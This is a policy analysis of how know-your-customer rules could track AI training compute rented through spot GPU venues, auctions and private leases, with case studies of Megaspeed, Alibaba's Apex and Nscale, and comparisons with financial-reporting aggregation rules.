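The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110 required roughly 100,000 chips in a single data center. California's SB 1047 set the same computing capacity but allowed the machines to be at different sites if fast data center networking connected them. The largest developers were already moving away from single sites. OpenAI and Google are known to have trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Limits on power and cooling are forcing clusters of more than 100,000 chips to spread beyond single data centers (Shilov 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*).

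Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites but predicts that developers will first build single sites of several gigawatts. Regulators know who these developers are in either case, so the problem is how to write the rule. It can count linked sites together, as the November export rule does.

Small distributed runs can stay under the export rule's threshold because they use few chips. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have 160 chips, or about 5.8 million TPP, less than half the threshold. Covenant-72B would have stayed under it even if all of its GPUs had been in one building, so counting the sites as one cluster wouldn't help. A cluster limit low enough to cover the run would also cover many ordinary startups.

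A centralized training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,250 H100s for 90 days. If Epoch AI's penalty for eight sites holds at this scale, a developer who spread the run over eight unconnected data centers would need 50% more chips, or about 610 at each site. None of those clusters would stand out by itself. But the run would be thirty times the size of Covenant-72B, and nobody has published a comparable one, so its feasibility can only be extrapolated from much smaller models.

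The penalty also helps the regulator. The developer would use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to get a model that a single cluster could produce with 10^25, so a threshold on total compute would apply sooner, provided that someone added up the compute used at the eight sites. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the title of an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, seems about right for frontier models. But for smaller models, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models regulation can reach if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centers.

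## What spot rental venues know about their buyers

Adding up a customer's compute across eight sites requires the sellers to know who the customer is. A short-term buyer may never deal with those sellers directly, because it can rent through a venue, a website or auction that offers machines from one or more owners. A venue might know more about its buyers than any single data center does, or it might know little beyond a card number. The best public evidence of what venues know is their terms of service. Lawyers write these to keep a company's options open, so they are a better guide to what a venue may ask its buyers than to its actual practice.

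### What buyers order and whom they pay

SF Compute (San Francisco Compute) comes close to a spot market in the trader's sense. Buyers choose the number of eight-GPU machines, the start time, the duration and the hourly price, and its ordering instructions use "now" as the start time. The smallest order seems to be one machine. Most virtual machines are ready in well under a minute, according to SF Compute's *GPU clusters*, and buyers don't need a long contract.

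SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) require buyers to pay first, either by putting money in an account or by using a credit card. If the venue can't fill an order at once, the order stays in the market and the venue puts a hold on the money. SF Compute has also offered automatic bidding, in which software keeps renting GPUs for the customer as long as the price stays below a chosen maximum. A customer could therefore make dozens of short rentals without placing any of them by hand.

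Computable sells H100 machines by the calendar week. *Buy and sell GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) describes Computable's first auction, which covered August to January. Bids were secret until July 31, and each winner paid what it had bid. A buyer who booked one of the suggested purchases in July, two machines for the last two weeks of October, made a short-term forward contract, not a spot rental. Computable therefore had more than two months to find out who the buyer was.

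Compute Exchange offers reserved capacity from more than 100 providers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Gixtools' *Compute Exchange aims to disrupt AI compute access with auction-based platform* reports that an early round of auctions offered both single servers and larger clusters. Bids were legally binding, and buyers had two hours at the end to raise them.

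The GPU cloud company Nebius has also held auctions. Its *Terms and Conditions of Auction for GPU Resources* allow it to set the minimum and maximum capacity in a bid and the minimum and maximum rental length. If a KYC rule applied only to orders above a certain size, a seller with this power could keep every order below that size.

The interruptible tier at AWS has no fixed duration. Customers rent from an AWS company, and their location determines which one. In the AWS (2022) customer agreement, for example, Australian customers contracted with an Australian AWS company.

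A duty to identify customers usually falls on the legal seller. SF Compute's buyers contract with and pay San Francisco Compute Trading Company LLC. TensorDock, another GPU marketplace, also contracts directly with its renters, according to its *Terms of Service*. Both companies would probably count as providers under Commerce's 2024 proposal, which treats US resellers as providers.

Compute Exchange seems to work differently. All its providers accept one service agreement, and after an auction it connects the winners with the providers. If that makes the provider the seller, the provider must identify the buyer, and Compute Exchange, which admitted the buyer, may have no such duty.

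### What the terms require and what they allow

To open an account at SF Compute, a customer submits an application and completes an "onboarding process". SF Compute's terms don't list the steps, so the process could be a thorough identity check or little more than a confirmation email. Each person who uses a company's account has to apply separately, which at least gives SF Compute more names than a shared login would.

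The customer also declares that it isn't on a US list of restricted parties, isn't based in a country under broad US sanctions, and isn't acting for anyone who is. The countries in the declaration include Iran, North Korea and Russia, but not China. These terms date from November 2025, a year before the export rule on remote access. A Chinese company on none of the lists could sign the declaration truthfully, so a foreign data center with several hundred GPUs to rent would still have to ask where the customer's parent was headquartered.

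SF Compute makes no warranty about "the identity, character or conduct" of its customers, so a data center renting out GPUs through the venue can't treat an approved account as a guarantee of who is behind it. The disclaimer is ordinary legal caution and doesn't show that the company checks nothing. SF Compute's terms for suppliers also ban hiding one's identity, for instance by forging IP addresses, but the company can enforce the ban only when it detects a violation.

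CUDO, another seller of cloud computing, also reserves the right to make access conditional on verification and customer information, but that wording does not require it to verify anyone. Solidus AI Tech's marketplace, however, requires customers to complete an identity check on themselves or their business before they can use its services.

| Venue | What every customer must do | What the venue may also do |
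|---|---|---|
| SF Compute | Apply, complete an unspecified onboarding process, sign a sanctions declaration | Monitor use and customer data to check compliance |
| TensorDock | Declare that it is renting for itself | Verify payment details |
| CUDO | Be an adult or a legal entity | Require verification and customer information |
| Solidus AI Tech | Pass an identity check and keep its details current | Choose whether to check the person, the business or both |

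Computable's home page doesn't mention identity checks, though buyers have to sign up to see the full auction rules. Some sellers advertise GPU rental without identity checks.

The terms alone don't show how much a typical venue knows about its buyers. CUDO might verify everyone, and SF Compute's onboarding might be stricter than Solidus AI Tech's check. To find out, a regulator would have to look at the venues' customer records, or sign up and see what the venues ask for.

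### Why a prepaid seller asks less

A provider that leases 1,000 H100s for two years at $2.74 per GPU-hour, with monthly payments, expects about $48 million. If the customer goes bankrupt after three months, the provider loses $42 million of that unless it finds someone else to rent the chips. It therefore has good reason to look at the customer's accounts, owners and business plans before signing.

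A provider that rents out the same chips for one day collects about $66,000 before the day starts. If the customer disappears afterwards, the provider loses nothing and can rent the chips to someone else. Prepayment therefore removes the commercial reason for a credit check, which would turn up much of the same information as a KYC check.

A prepaid seller still cares whether a payment is genuine, because if the card is stolen, the bank may reverse the payment after the GPUs have done the work. This is probably why SF Compute can limit or stop accepting card payments, and why TensorDock can verify payment details. These checks help somewhat with identification, because banks have to identify their customers and investigators can trace a payment to an account. But that only identifies whoever paid, which may be a reseller or a shell company.

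Instant delivery also discourages venues from checking buyers, because a seller can't store an unused GPU-hour and sell it later, a problem the CFTC compares with electricity. A provider that holds 1,000 H100s idle for an hour during a check gives up $2,740. The buyer may also go to a less careful venue that doesn't make it wait, which is an argument for a rule that covers all venues.

People can't review every order at this speed. Commerce estimated that identifying a customer and filing the record takes 20 minutes of staff time, and SF Compute's machines start in under a minute. But software can do some checks instantly, and SF Compute's system already compares each order with the money in the customer's account before trying to fill it. The same system could add the order to the customer's running total, or stop an account with an unknown parent company from renting 750 H100s abroad, roughly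 the number that triggers the export rule. Most orders would pass without delay, and a person would review the few that didn't.

### Verifying a customer once

A GPU venue could verify a customer's identity once, when the customer opens an account, and then accept orders without checking again, as brokerages do with share trades. Commerce's account rule and Solidus AI Tech both take this approach. If the check takes 20 minutes and Company B then places 730 orders, the check averages less than two seconds per order.

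This is a good answer to the claim that spot rental is too fast for KYC. It doesn't help new customers who want GPUs tonight, but a venue could limit them to one machine until they pass the check. Eight H100s running for three days perform about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a third of what the earlier fine-tuning example needed. That allowance would be of little use for training, though it might be enough for a hacker. The venue would also have to detect when the same person kept opening new accounts.

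Renting GPU time is less like buying shares once the account is open. A broker's customer owns its shares until it sells them, and the proceeds normally go back to that customer. But anyone with the login can use rented GPU time, and by the next day only the venue's records of it remain. SF Compute forbids customers to share logins, but a customer who has prepaid for a week and gives its login to another company risks little more than that week's rent.

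Information about a customer also goes out of date. A startup that passed the check in January may have a new owner by June, and the venue won't find out unless it asks again. Repeating the check periodically would help, as would repeating it when an account that usually rents one machine rents fifty.

Even a perfect check at sign-up establishes only who the customer is, not how much compute they will use or what for. A broker's duties also continue after sign-up. One check may therefore be enough for a rule triggered by opening an account, but not for one triggered by total compute.

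### What a central venue can see

The biggest problem for a regulator was that Company B split its rental of 1,000 GPUs among five unconnected sellers. Each seller saw only a customer renting 200 GPUs for about $13,000 a day. If B rented them all through one venue, that venue would see all 1,000 and could tell when B passed Egan and Heim's threshold.

A customer's bookings and unfilled orders may also show a venue what the customer plans to do. SF Compute illustrates its resale service with a customer who buys another month of capacity every month, so that it always has six months booked. Under its terms, SF Compute owns all data on bids, offers and trading volumes, so it could study buying patterns without asking customers for anything new.

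A central venue can also leave GPU owners knowing less about their buyers. Nvidia runs a service that matches customers with cloud companies, and its users must register with a business email address. Nvidia's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* say the service hides each side's identity from the other throughout selection and negotiation, so that matches are based on technical specifications. This may well make competition fairer, but the cloud company can't check who the customer is until after negotiating, when it will have a strong interest in completing the deal.

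This is a problem for the November export rule, which depends on what a data center's operator knows. If the venue doesn't share B's name, the five operators lack that knowledge, and whether the venue needs its own license is as unclear as it is for a reseller. A central venue would help a regulator most if the law imposed a duty on the venue itself, or at least required it to give the operators the customer's name.

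However, no venue sees the whole market. Even Hyperbolic reaches only about a tenth of the providers that sell GPU capacity. If a buyer uses several venues, no single venue sees all of its purchases, much as no single data center would if the buyer used several of those. A regulator would have fewer companies to ask if the buyer used venues.

### When the buyer isn't the user

Resale is a normal part of business on some venues. SF Compute reports that its customers recover, on average, a quarter of what they pay by reselling capacity they don't need. Computable always quotes a price at which it will buy back unused weeks.

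With this much resale, a list of purchases is a poor record of use. Suppose a company buys 1,000 H100s for 90 days, or 2.16 million GPU-hours, and resells 400 of them on the same venue for the whole period, leaving about 1.3 million GPU-hours that it uses itself. If the venue adds up everyone's purchases, it counts the 864,000 resold GPU-hours twice. If it counts only the first sale, the companies that used the 400 GPUs don't appear.

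The venue can record which account has access to each machine in each hour. It needs that information anyway to let one customer in and shut the other out when time is resold. So resale on the venue doesn't have to hide any customer, as long as the know-your-customer rule counts access instead of purchases.

Counting access also avoids flagging buyers who never use a GPU. A customer of Computable could buy several weeks of GPU time for January and sell them back at a higher price before January comes. A count of purchases would record this trader as a large user of compute. SF Compute leaves less room for such trading, because its customers agree to take delivery and need permission to resell what they don't use.

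Resale outside the venue is much harder to deal with. If a customer rents 100 machines and gives another company the logins, the venue sees only the original account. SF Compute prohibits this, and TensorDock's customers declare that they are renting on their own behalf and "not for resale or use by another entity". These clauses let the venue close an account once it discovers a violation, but they don't help it find out who is using the machines.

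Such a declaration can also be hard to apply to honest customers. A contractor training a model for a client might sincerely say that it is renting GPUs for itself, because it operates the machines, even though the client gets the model. A company that runs a chatbot on rented GPUs serves thousands of outside users, and nobody would want a venue to identify each of them. KYC rules therefore need to specify whether the "user" is the person who controls the machines or the one who ends up with the model. Commerce's proposal addressed this in its reporting rule, which covered a US company training a model for a foreign customer.

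### GPU futures

Short-term rental prices may soon matter to people who never rent a GPU, because CME Group plans to offer futures based on them. The futures will use indexes from the data company Silicon Data. According to CME Group, the indexes track hourly on-demand prices for H100s and B200s at specialist GPU clouds and exclude the largest cloud companies. A one-cent change in the hourly price changes the value of a 730-GPU-hour contract by $7.30. CME Group plans to list a contract for each of the next 36 months.

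These futures pay out only cash, so a trader who bought about 9,600 contracts, enough to cover the H100-hours needed for a 10^25 FLOP training run, would receive no compute. The Bank Secrecy Act would still require the trader's broker to identify the trader, but no comparable US rule yet requires a GPU venue to identify someone renting the actual chips.

The CFTC has delayed the contracts twice. In September it told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to November 9, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. CME agreed on November 4 to wait another 60 days, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), provided that no other regulated exchange lists a similar contract in the meantime. Trading can't begin before early 2027.

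CME's condition probably reflects an earlier grievance. Its chief executive, Terry Duffy, had questioned the length of the review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The exchange operator ICE and the company Architect are also preparing contracts, based on other price indexes (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). The CFTC's request for comment drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

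Much of the argument is about whether somebody could manipulate the indexes. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the startup Compute Desk, told the CFTC that an index of on-demand and short-term rentals would very probably be manipulated, because there are few trades and moving the price costs little. (Compute Desk is building its own infrastructure for compute futures, so Bahou has a commercial interest in the question.) A trader holding 5,000 contracts would gain $36,500 for every cent the index rose. Renting 100 GPUs for a day at 50 cents above the market price would cost $1,200 extra. Whether that could move the index by a cent depends on how many other rentals go into it.

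Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, raised a related worry, also reported by 金融界, that companies with the same owner could trade with one another to create an impression of demand. A venue can't detect this if it knows only its customers' account names. It has to know who owns those companies, which a KYC rule for compute would also require. Prepayment had taken away the venue's commercial reason to identify beneficial owners, but it may regain one if futures depend on its prices.

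In its request for comment, the CFTC asked whether compute markets raise greater KYC and money-laundering concerns than older commodity markets do. It also asked whether a futures exchange should have to arrange to share information with every venue and provider whose prices go into the index. The purpose would be to protect the price, but the exchange might also be able to connect one customer's rentals across several venues.

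Futures might also make the spot market bigger. As Dina explains, a data center can sell futures to lock in its income. Suppose an operator with 1,000 H100s sells 1,000 contracts for March at $2.70 and the index ends at $2.20. The futures pay it $365,000, about what it lost to lower rental prices if all its GPUs stayed rented. With this protection, the operator has less need for a two-year lease, and its lenders may be more willing to let it rent by the day. More of its capacity could then go to short-term renters, whom sellers have the least commercial reason to investigate.

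Don Wilson, who founded the trading firm DRW, expects such contracts to lower the cost of capital for compute (Kutler, 2026, *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*). He has a stake in the outcome because he co-founded Compute Exchange and DRW backs Silicon Data, whose founder, Carmen Li, now also runs Compute Exchange.

The effect of futures on spot trading could be small. Unlike a long lease, futures don't protect an operator against idle GPUs, and an index of specialist cloud prices may not match the prices a particular operator gets. The CFTC asked whether listed futures would change how providers structure private reservations or divide capacity among buyers, but any answer is a guess until trading starts.

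## What private contracts hide, and what reported cases show

The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that most of the money in GPU rental is still in over-the-counter contracts. The seller in such a contract usually knows its customer far better than a spot venue does. Regulators and the rest of the market know far less about the customer, and sometimes don't know that it exists.

### What a private contract contains

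Customers who want the newest chips generally have to commit for years. Stevens (2026), in *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*, reports that getting Nvidia's B300 in December 2026 required a two-year commitment, a minimum payment, and 25 to 30 percent upfront. The figures come from Aran Khanna, whose company insures customers against committing to more than they use and so has some interest in making the terms sound harsh. The minimum payment resembles the "take or pay" clauses that Squire Patton Boggs describes in older gas contracts, under which a buyer pays for the agreed quantity even if it takes less.

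Under Khanna's terms, a customer with a $48 million lease like the one in the earlier bankruptcy example would pay $12 million to $14 million before the lease started. If that customer failed after three months, the provider would be about $30 million short instead of $42 million. The provider would therefore still have good reason to study the customer's accounts and owners.

The contract also covers who may use the GPUs and for what. According to A&O Shearman, providers increasingly ask for detailed promises about end users and end uses, because a change in export controls could make the service illegal during the lease. The parties also negotiate who may end the contract if that happens, and what it costs to leave early. A customer that subleases its GPUs to another company may break its promise about end users. But The Information reported in December that some AI startups were quietly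 renting out servers, which suggests that some contracts allow subleasing or that some customers do it without asking the provider.

A lawsuit is one of the few ways outsiders get to read a private contract. An arbitration clause can keep a dispute out of court, so the public may never hear of it. Squire Patton Boggs notes that courts and arbitrators have different confidentiality rules, and advises customers to consider this before they sign.

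### Who gets to read it

Lenders often see these contracts. According to A&O Shearman, when a provider borrows to buy GPUs, the lender may take over rights under the provider's most important customer contracts as security, and will look closely at anything that would let a customer leave early.

Many compute providers own GPUs but rent the building and power from data center owners, who do their own checks. In May 2025, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, recorded a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts with the Malaysian data center company YTL DC South. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters summary of Megaspeed's internal records, puts the agreement's value at $897 million and says it required a $300 million bank guarantee. The guarantee, a bank's promise to pay if Megaspeed didn't, would have covered more than two years'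 rent. A bank is unlikely to guarantee that much for a company it hasn't examined.

However, each of these parties mainly investigates the company that owes it money. The data center owner and the bank investigate Megaspeed, and only Megaspeed has a direct reason to investigate the company using the GPUs. If that company is a subsidiary or a reseller, even Megaspeed may not know about its parent company or its customers.

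Little of this information reaches a regulator, apart from license applications under the November export rule. Market analysts don't see much of it either. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The largest tenant there files no annual report with US regulators, and several of the largest data center owners have never listed on a stock exchange. Everlyn and colleagues had to work from data on individual buildings. Outsiders who can't agree on a country's total capacity have little chance of working out how much one customer has leased.

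### Why private contracts are hard to add up

Even a regulator that obtained the contracts would have trouble calculating how much compute each customer had bought, as Megaspeed's records show. Reuters reviewed 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 totaling about $13.3 billion, but that figure mixes deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping transactions, so it doesn't measure sales, let alone compute.

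The units vary from entry to entry. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 chips for $804 million, or $3.2 million each, which suggests that a module is a full rack of 72 GPUs. Another entry covers 2,248 "computing modules" for a customer at $445 million, or about $198,000 each. Those are probably eight-GPU servers, so a regulator who counted modules could misjudge the number of GPUs by a factor of nine. A third entry gives no number of chips, only 44,820 petaflops (10^15 FLOP/s) of computing capacity. That would be about 45,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit numbers, but half as many if it is for 8-bit numbers.

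Amendments can also make the size of a deal unclear. Two entries from March 2025, one for 615 systems and one for 440, amend the same agreement. The customer was getting 1,055 systems if the second amendment added to the first, or 440 if it replaced the first. The Straits Times describes the $1.52 billion for the 440 systems as a refundable deposit, while AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), also a Reuters story, calls it an order. The records also include about $300 million of cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Adding these to outside sales might count the same GPUs twice.

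None of this has to be deliberate. Companies write contracts to suit each deal and amend them when chips arrive late or prices change. Spot orders are much easier to add up because each one lists the GPU model, the number of machines and the hours, but it is difficult to collect them from all the sellers.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore company

Megaspeed is also the best-documented example of a Chinese company obtaining computing power abroad. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). One of Megaspeed's main customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Export controls barred Alibaba and its subsidiaries from buying advanced chips without a license, but generally allowed them to rent.

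The arrangement was a private agreement for computing services that runs to March 2028. The 44,820 petaflops came from a $1.1 billion supplement, due for delivery by the end of February 2026. At 16 bits, that capacity is about 60 times the threshold in the November export rule, and it would still be 15 times if the figure were for 4-bit numbers. Running at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 65 days. No short-term venue discussed so far could supply a cluster of that size.

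The deposits in the records are unusual because they seem to have been large enough to pay for most of the hardware. Apex's two March 2025 deposits work out at about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix paid about $3.2 million per GB300 module that July, or $3.8 million with additional components, though the systems may not have been the same model. In an ordinary lease, the provider worries about whether the customer will pay, but here the customer had much more reason to worry about whether it could get its refundable deposit back.

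Corporate records support this reading. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Speedmatrix had pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026. So a long contract doesn't always give the seller a credit reason to investigate its customer. The seller lacks that reason if the customer pays most of the cost in advance, much as it does with a prepaid spot customer.

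Megaspeed presumably knew it was dealing with Alibaba anyway, given the size of the deposits and the negotiations they must have involved. It is less clear what happened beyond Apex. AsiaOne says the records don't show who finally used the computing power or whether Chinese companies accessed it remotely, and they don't show any hardware going to China. Reuters also couldn't establish which of the recorded deals went ahead.

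The data center owners were one step further removed from Apex. One owner, DayOne, had rented 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, enough for roughly 13,000 H100s. DayOne told its lenders in late November that it was ending the contracts, according to people familiar with the matter cited in ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). By then the US government had put Speedmatrix on a public blacklist. A DayOne employee who checked the tenant's name would have found Speedmatrix and its parent, Megaspeed, but would have needed Speedmatrix's customer records or a search for the pledge to find Apex.

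### Was the arrangement lawful?

Renting computing power to Apex was probably lawful in itself before November 2026. Even before the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, it evidently thought the law didn't cover remote access. Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the House passed a similar bill in 2024, which died in the Senate.

According to AsiaOne, rules from 2023 aimed to curb shipments of restricted chips that others acquired on behalf of Chinese companies. If Apex paid for particular servers and held a claim on them, a regulator might argue that Speedmatrix had bought them on Apex's behalf. The records offer some support for that argument, because the customer agreement for 2,248 modules matches a Speedmatrix purchase of exactly 2,248 H200 servers, for $547 million. Megaspeed could reply that every provider buys hardware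 to meet its customers' orders, and that it owned and operated the servers throughout. No court or agency has publicly decided the point, and Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone had obtained US licenses where the law required them.

The strongest official action so far came on November 23, 2026, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips but doesn't state that any diversion took place. The listing therefore reflects a judgment about risk by a committee of government departments and is not a finding of guilt.

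The companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed has said that it complies with all applicable US and local laws on shipments of advanced technology (ChinaTechNews, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and promised to fight it (Liang, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, 2026). The company also said that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026). Nvidia told Reuters that its policy is to comply with export controls and that it was cooperating with congressional investigators.

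An American short seller, Culper Research, had drawn attention to the link between the two companies in May 2026, alleging that Alibaba might have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, so its report needed checking. The corporate records and the size of the deposits make the financing claim look fairly plausible, but they don't show that chips went to China. Reporters took a much closer interest in Megaspeed in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, who Megaspeed says left the company in August 2025.

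### ByteDance and Tencent at Nscale

Megaspeed was obscure, but Nscale, a British GPU cloud, has signed deals with Microsoft and Anthropic and has filed to sell shares in the United States. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes Nscale's lease of GPUs in Norway to Spring (SG), a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's creator, ByteDance. Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

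A provider that earns nearly three quarters of its revenue from one customer knows who that customer is, but Nscale's customer was harder for outsiders to identify. Nscale's share-offering documents didn't mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer, so readers had to know or find out who owned Spring. A beneficial-owner check would have established that with very little work.

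The lease, like other rentals abroad at the time, was probably lawful when it began. At about 36,000 TPP each, the 2,000 B200s total about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold in the November rule. Nscale would therefore now need a license to continue the lease past the February deadline. Training on the same chips at 40 percent of peak speed would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in about 64 days.

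Nscale's business with Chinese companies turned out to be larger than the share documents had suggested. The Financial Times reported that Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources for some details. In the largest deal described, Tencent would use about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. That deal may not have begun, since EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) says the agreements were at different stages and that Tencent "plans to" lease the capacity.

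At the B200 rate of $6.62 per GPU-hour, renting 6,000 chips would cost nearly $350 million a year, though a long lease would usually be cheaper. If each GB300 chip has at least as much TPP as a B200, the cluster would have at least 18 times the TPP that the November rule allows without a license. Nscale is British, so any further shipments of advanced chips to its Indonesian site would need a license too.

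In the Norwegian case, a KYC duty to identify Spring's owner would have added little to what Nscale already knew. Nscale had no duty to tell a government who the owner was. A rule that required sellers to identify their customers without reporting them to a government would have left outsiders uninformed until Nscale decided to sell shares.

### Cases about chips, not access

Some widely reported cases involve hardware that went into China, and a KYC rule for rentals isn't designed to catch them. Bloomberg reported in November that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. If the report is right, the users have the machines themselves, and no provider abroad can cut them off.

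Malaysia and Singapore are also investigating chip shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, the total would be about 7,300. Charges are allegations until a court rules on them.

These cases bear on rental in that a compute provider makes a convenient cover for a smuggler. It has an ordinary reason to order thousands of GPUs, and its customers never need to see them. Megaspeed has responded to the suspicion by announcing an audit of its inventory. Counting the GPUs in a data center would reveal whether any are missing but wouldn't identify who has been logging in to them.

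### Why no spot cases have come to light

None of the cases above used spot rental. The closest example is a set of monthly computing-service agreements between Megaspeed and Apex in late 2024, each worth $14 million to $16 million. At the H100 price used here, $15 million would rent about 7,500 GPUs for a month, which could perform roughly 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule that compared each order separately with a 10^25 FLOP threshold would have missed all of them, although any two together would exceed it. But these were private deals between companies that went on to do billions of dollars of business, and Megaspeed could have added up the orders from its own records.

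The known cases don't rule out that some customers train models on spot rentals to avoid attention. Those cases came to light through a register of pledged assets, a share offering, leaked contract approvals and people who talked to reporters, all of which large leases produce. A customer who rents 200 GPUs a day from each of several venues doesn't need a bank guarantee or a seven-year building lease. Only the venues see the card payments and login records, so a short seller would find little.

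Suppose, for illustration, that ten barred companies use long leases and ten use spot rentals, and that each lease has a 30 percent chance of becoming public but each series of spot rentals has only a 1 percent chance. We would expect to hear of about three leases, but there would be about a 90 percent chance (0.99^10) of hearing of no spot cases, even though half the companies were using spot. If spot cases were as easy to find as leases, that chance would be less than 3 percent (0.7^10). The absence of spot cases is therefore good evidence that barred companies don't use spot rentals only if somebody would have noticed such cases, and nobody appears to have been looking through venues' customer records.

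There are also ordinary reasons to expect few such cases before November 2026. A Chinese company could rent abroad openly, so it had no need to split its purchases, and a long lease gave it a linked cluster at a lower price. Alibaba and Tencent wanted far more GPUs than short-term venues offer. Only ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway are close to the number a customer could rent through a short-term product such as AWS's Capacity Blocks.

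The November rule changes the first of these reasons, because a barred company now has a motive to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers. The cases from 2024 to 2026 show how companies behaved when renting was generally legal, so they are a weak guide to how the same companies will behave now.

Reporters' interests have probably shaped the record as well. Export controls make it news when a Chinese technology company rents Nvidia chips. An American startup that trains a large model on weekly rentals breaks no rule, so hardly anyone would report it, though a government trying to track powerful models might want to know.

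### Spot rental and private contracts compared

A long lease puts most of the information a regulator would want in one seller's files. This helps if the seller is honest and has to report, but it helps little if the seller wants to hide its customer's name. The November listing treated both Megaspeed and its customer, Apex, as risks, so a rule that relied on Megaspeed to report Apex would have relied on a company that was itself considered a risk. Spot venues have less of a stake in any single customer, but they also know less about each one.

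| | Spot rental | Private contract |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's knowledge | Payment details, usage and whatever the venue asks at sign-up; little commercial reason to ask who owns the customer | Usually the customer's finances, owners and plans; less reason to investigate if the customer pays most of the cost in advance; may stop at a subsidiary |
| Regulator's view | Some public prices, but no names; the regulator has to ask each venue | Very little before a license application, a share offering or a leak; after that, detailed documents from one seller |
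| Time for review | Minutes, unless the venue checks the account beforehand | Usually weeks or months before the GPUs are ready |
| Ease of aggregation | Simple arithmetic, because orders state GPUs and hours; hard to collect from several sellers | One seller often holds the whole total; amendments, deposits and inconsistent units make it hard to calculate |
| Resale risk | Frequent resale; the venue can record it on its own system but can't easily detect a shared login | The contract can forbid it, but a customer or its subsidiary has years in which to pass capacity on |

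## How finance adds up split trades, and how compute providers could

A regulator could easily add up spot orders, but would first have to collect them from every seller. Financial regulators have worked on similar problems for decades, in cash, futures, shares and private derivatives. The buyer from the earlier example, who rents 100 H100s a day from each of ten sellers for 90 days, is a good test of their methods. Each seller takes in about $6,600 a day from this buyer and supplies 216,000 GPU-hours over the 90 days.

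### Cash over $10,000

A US bank has to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires the bank to treat several cash transactions across its domestic branches as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day.

A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch on Monday morning and $5,000 at another that afternoon has therefore made a reportable deposit, if the bank knows both are for the same person. If the customer makes the second deposit on Tuesday, or at a different bank, the rule doesn't add them up. A compute rule with this design would miss the ten-seller buyer, because each seller would count only one day's 2,400 GPU-hours.

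The law fills the gap by punishing the customer. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to try to evade the reporting requirement by causing a bank not to file a report, even if the attempt fails. The penalty is up to five years in prison, according to FindLaw's *§ 5324*, or up to ten if the customer is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. Since Congress changed the law in 1994, prosecutors no longer have to prove willfulness, only that the defendant acted in order to evade the report, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*.

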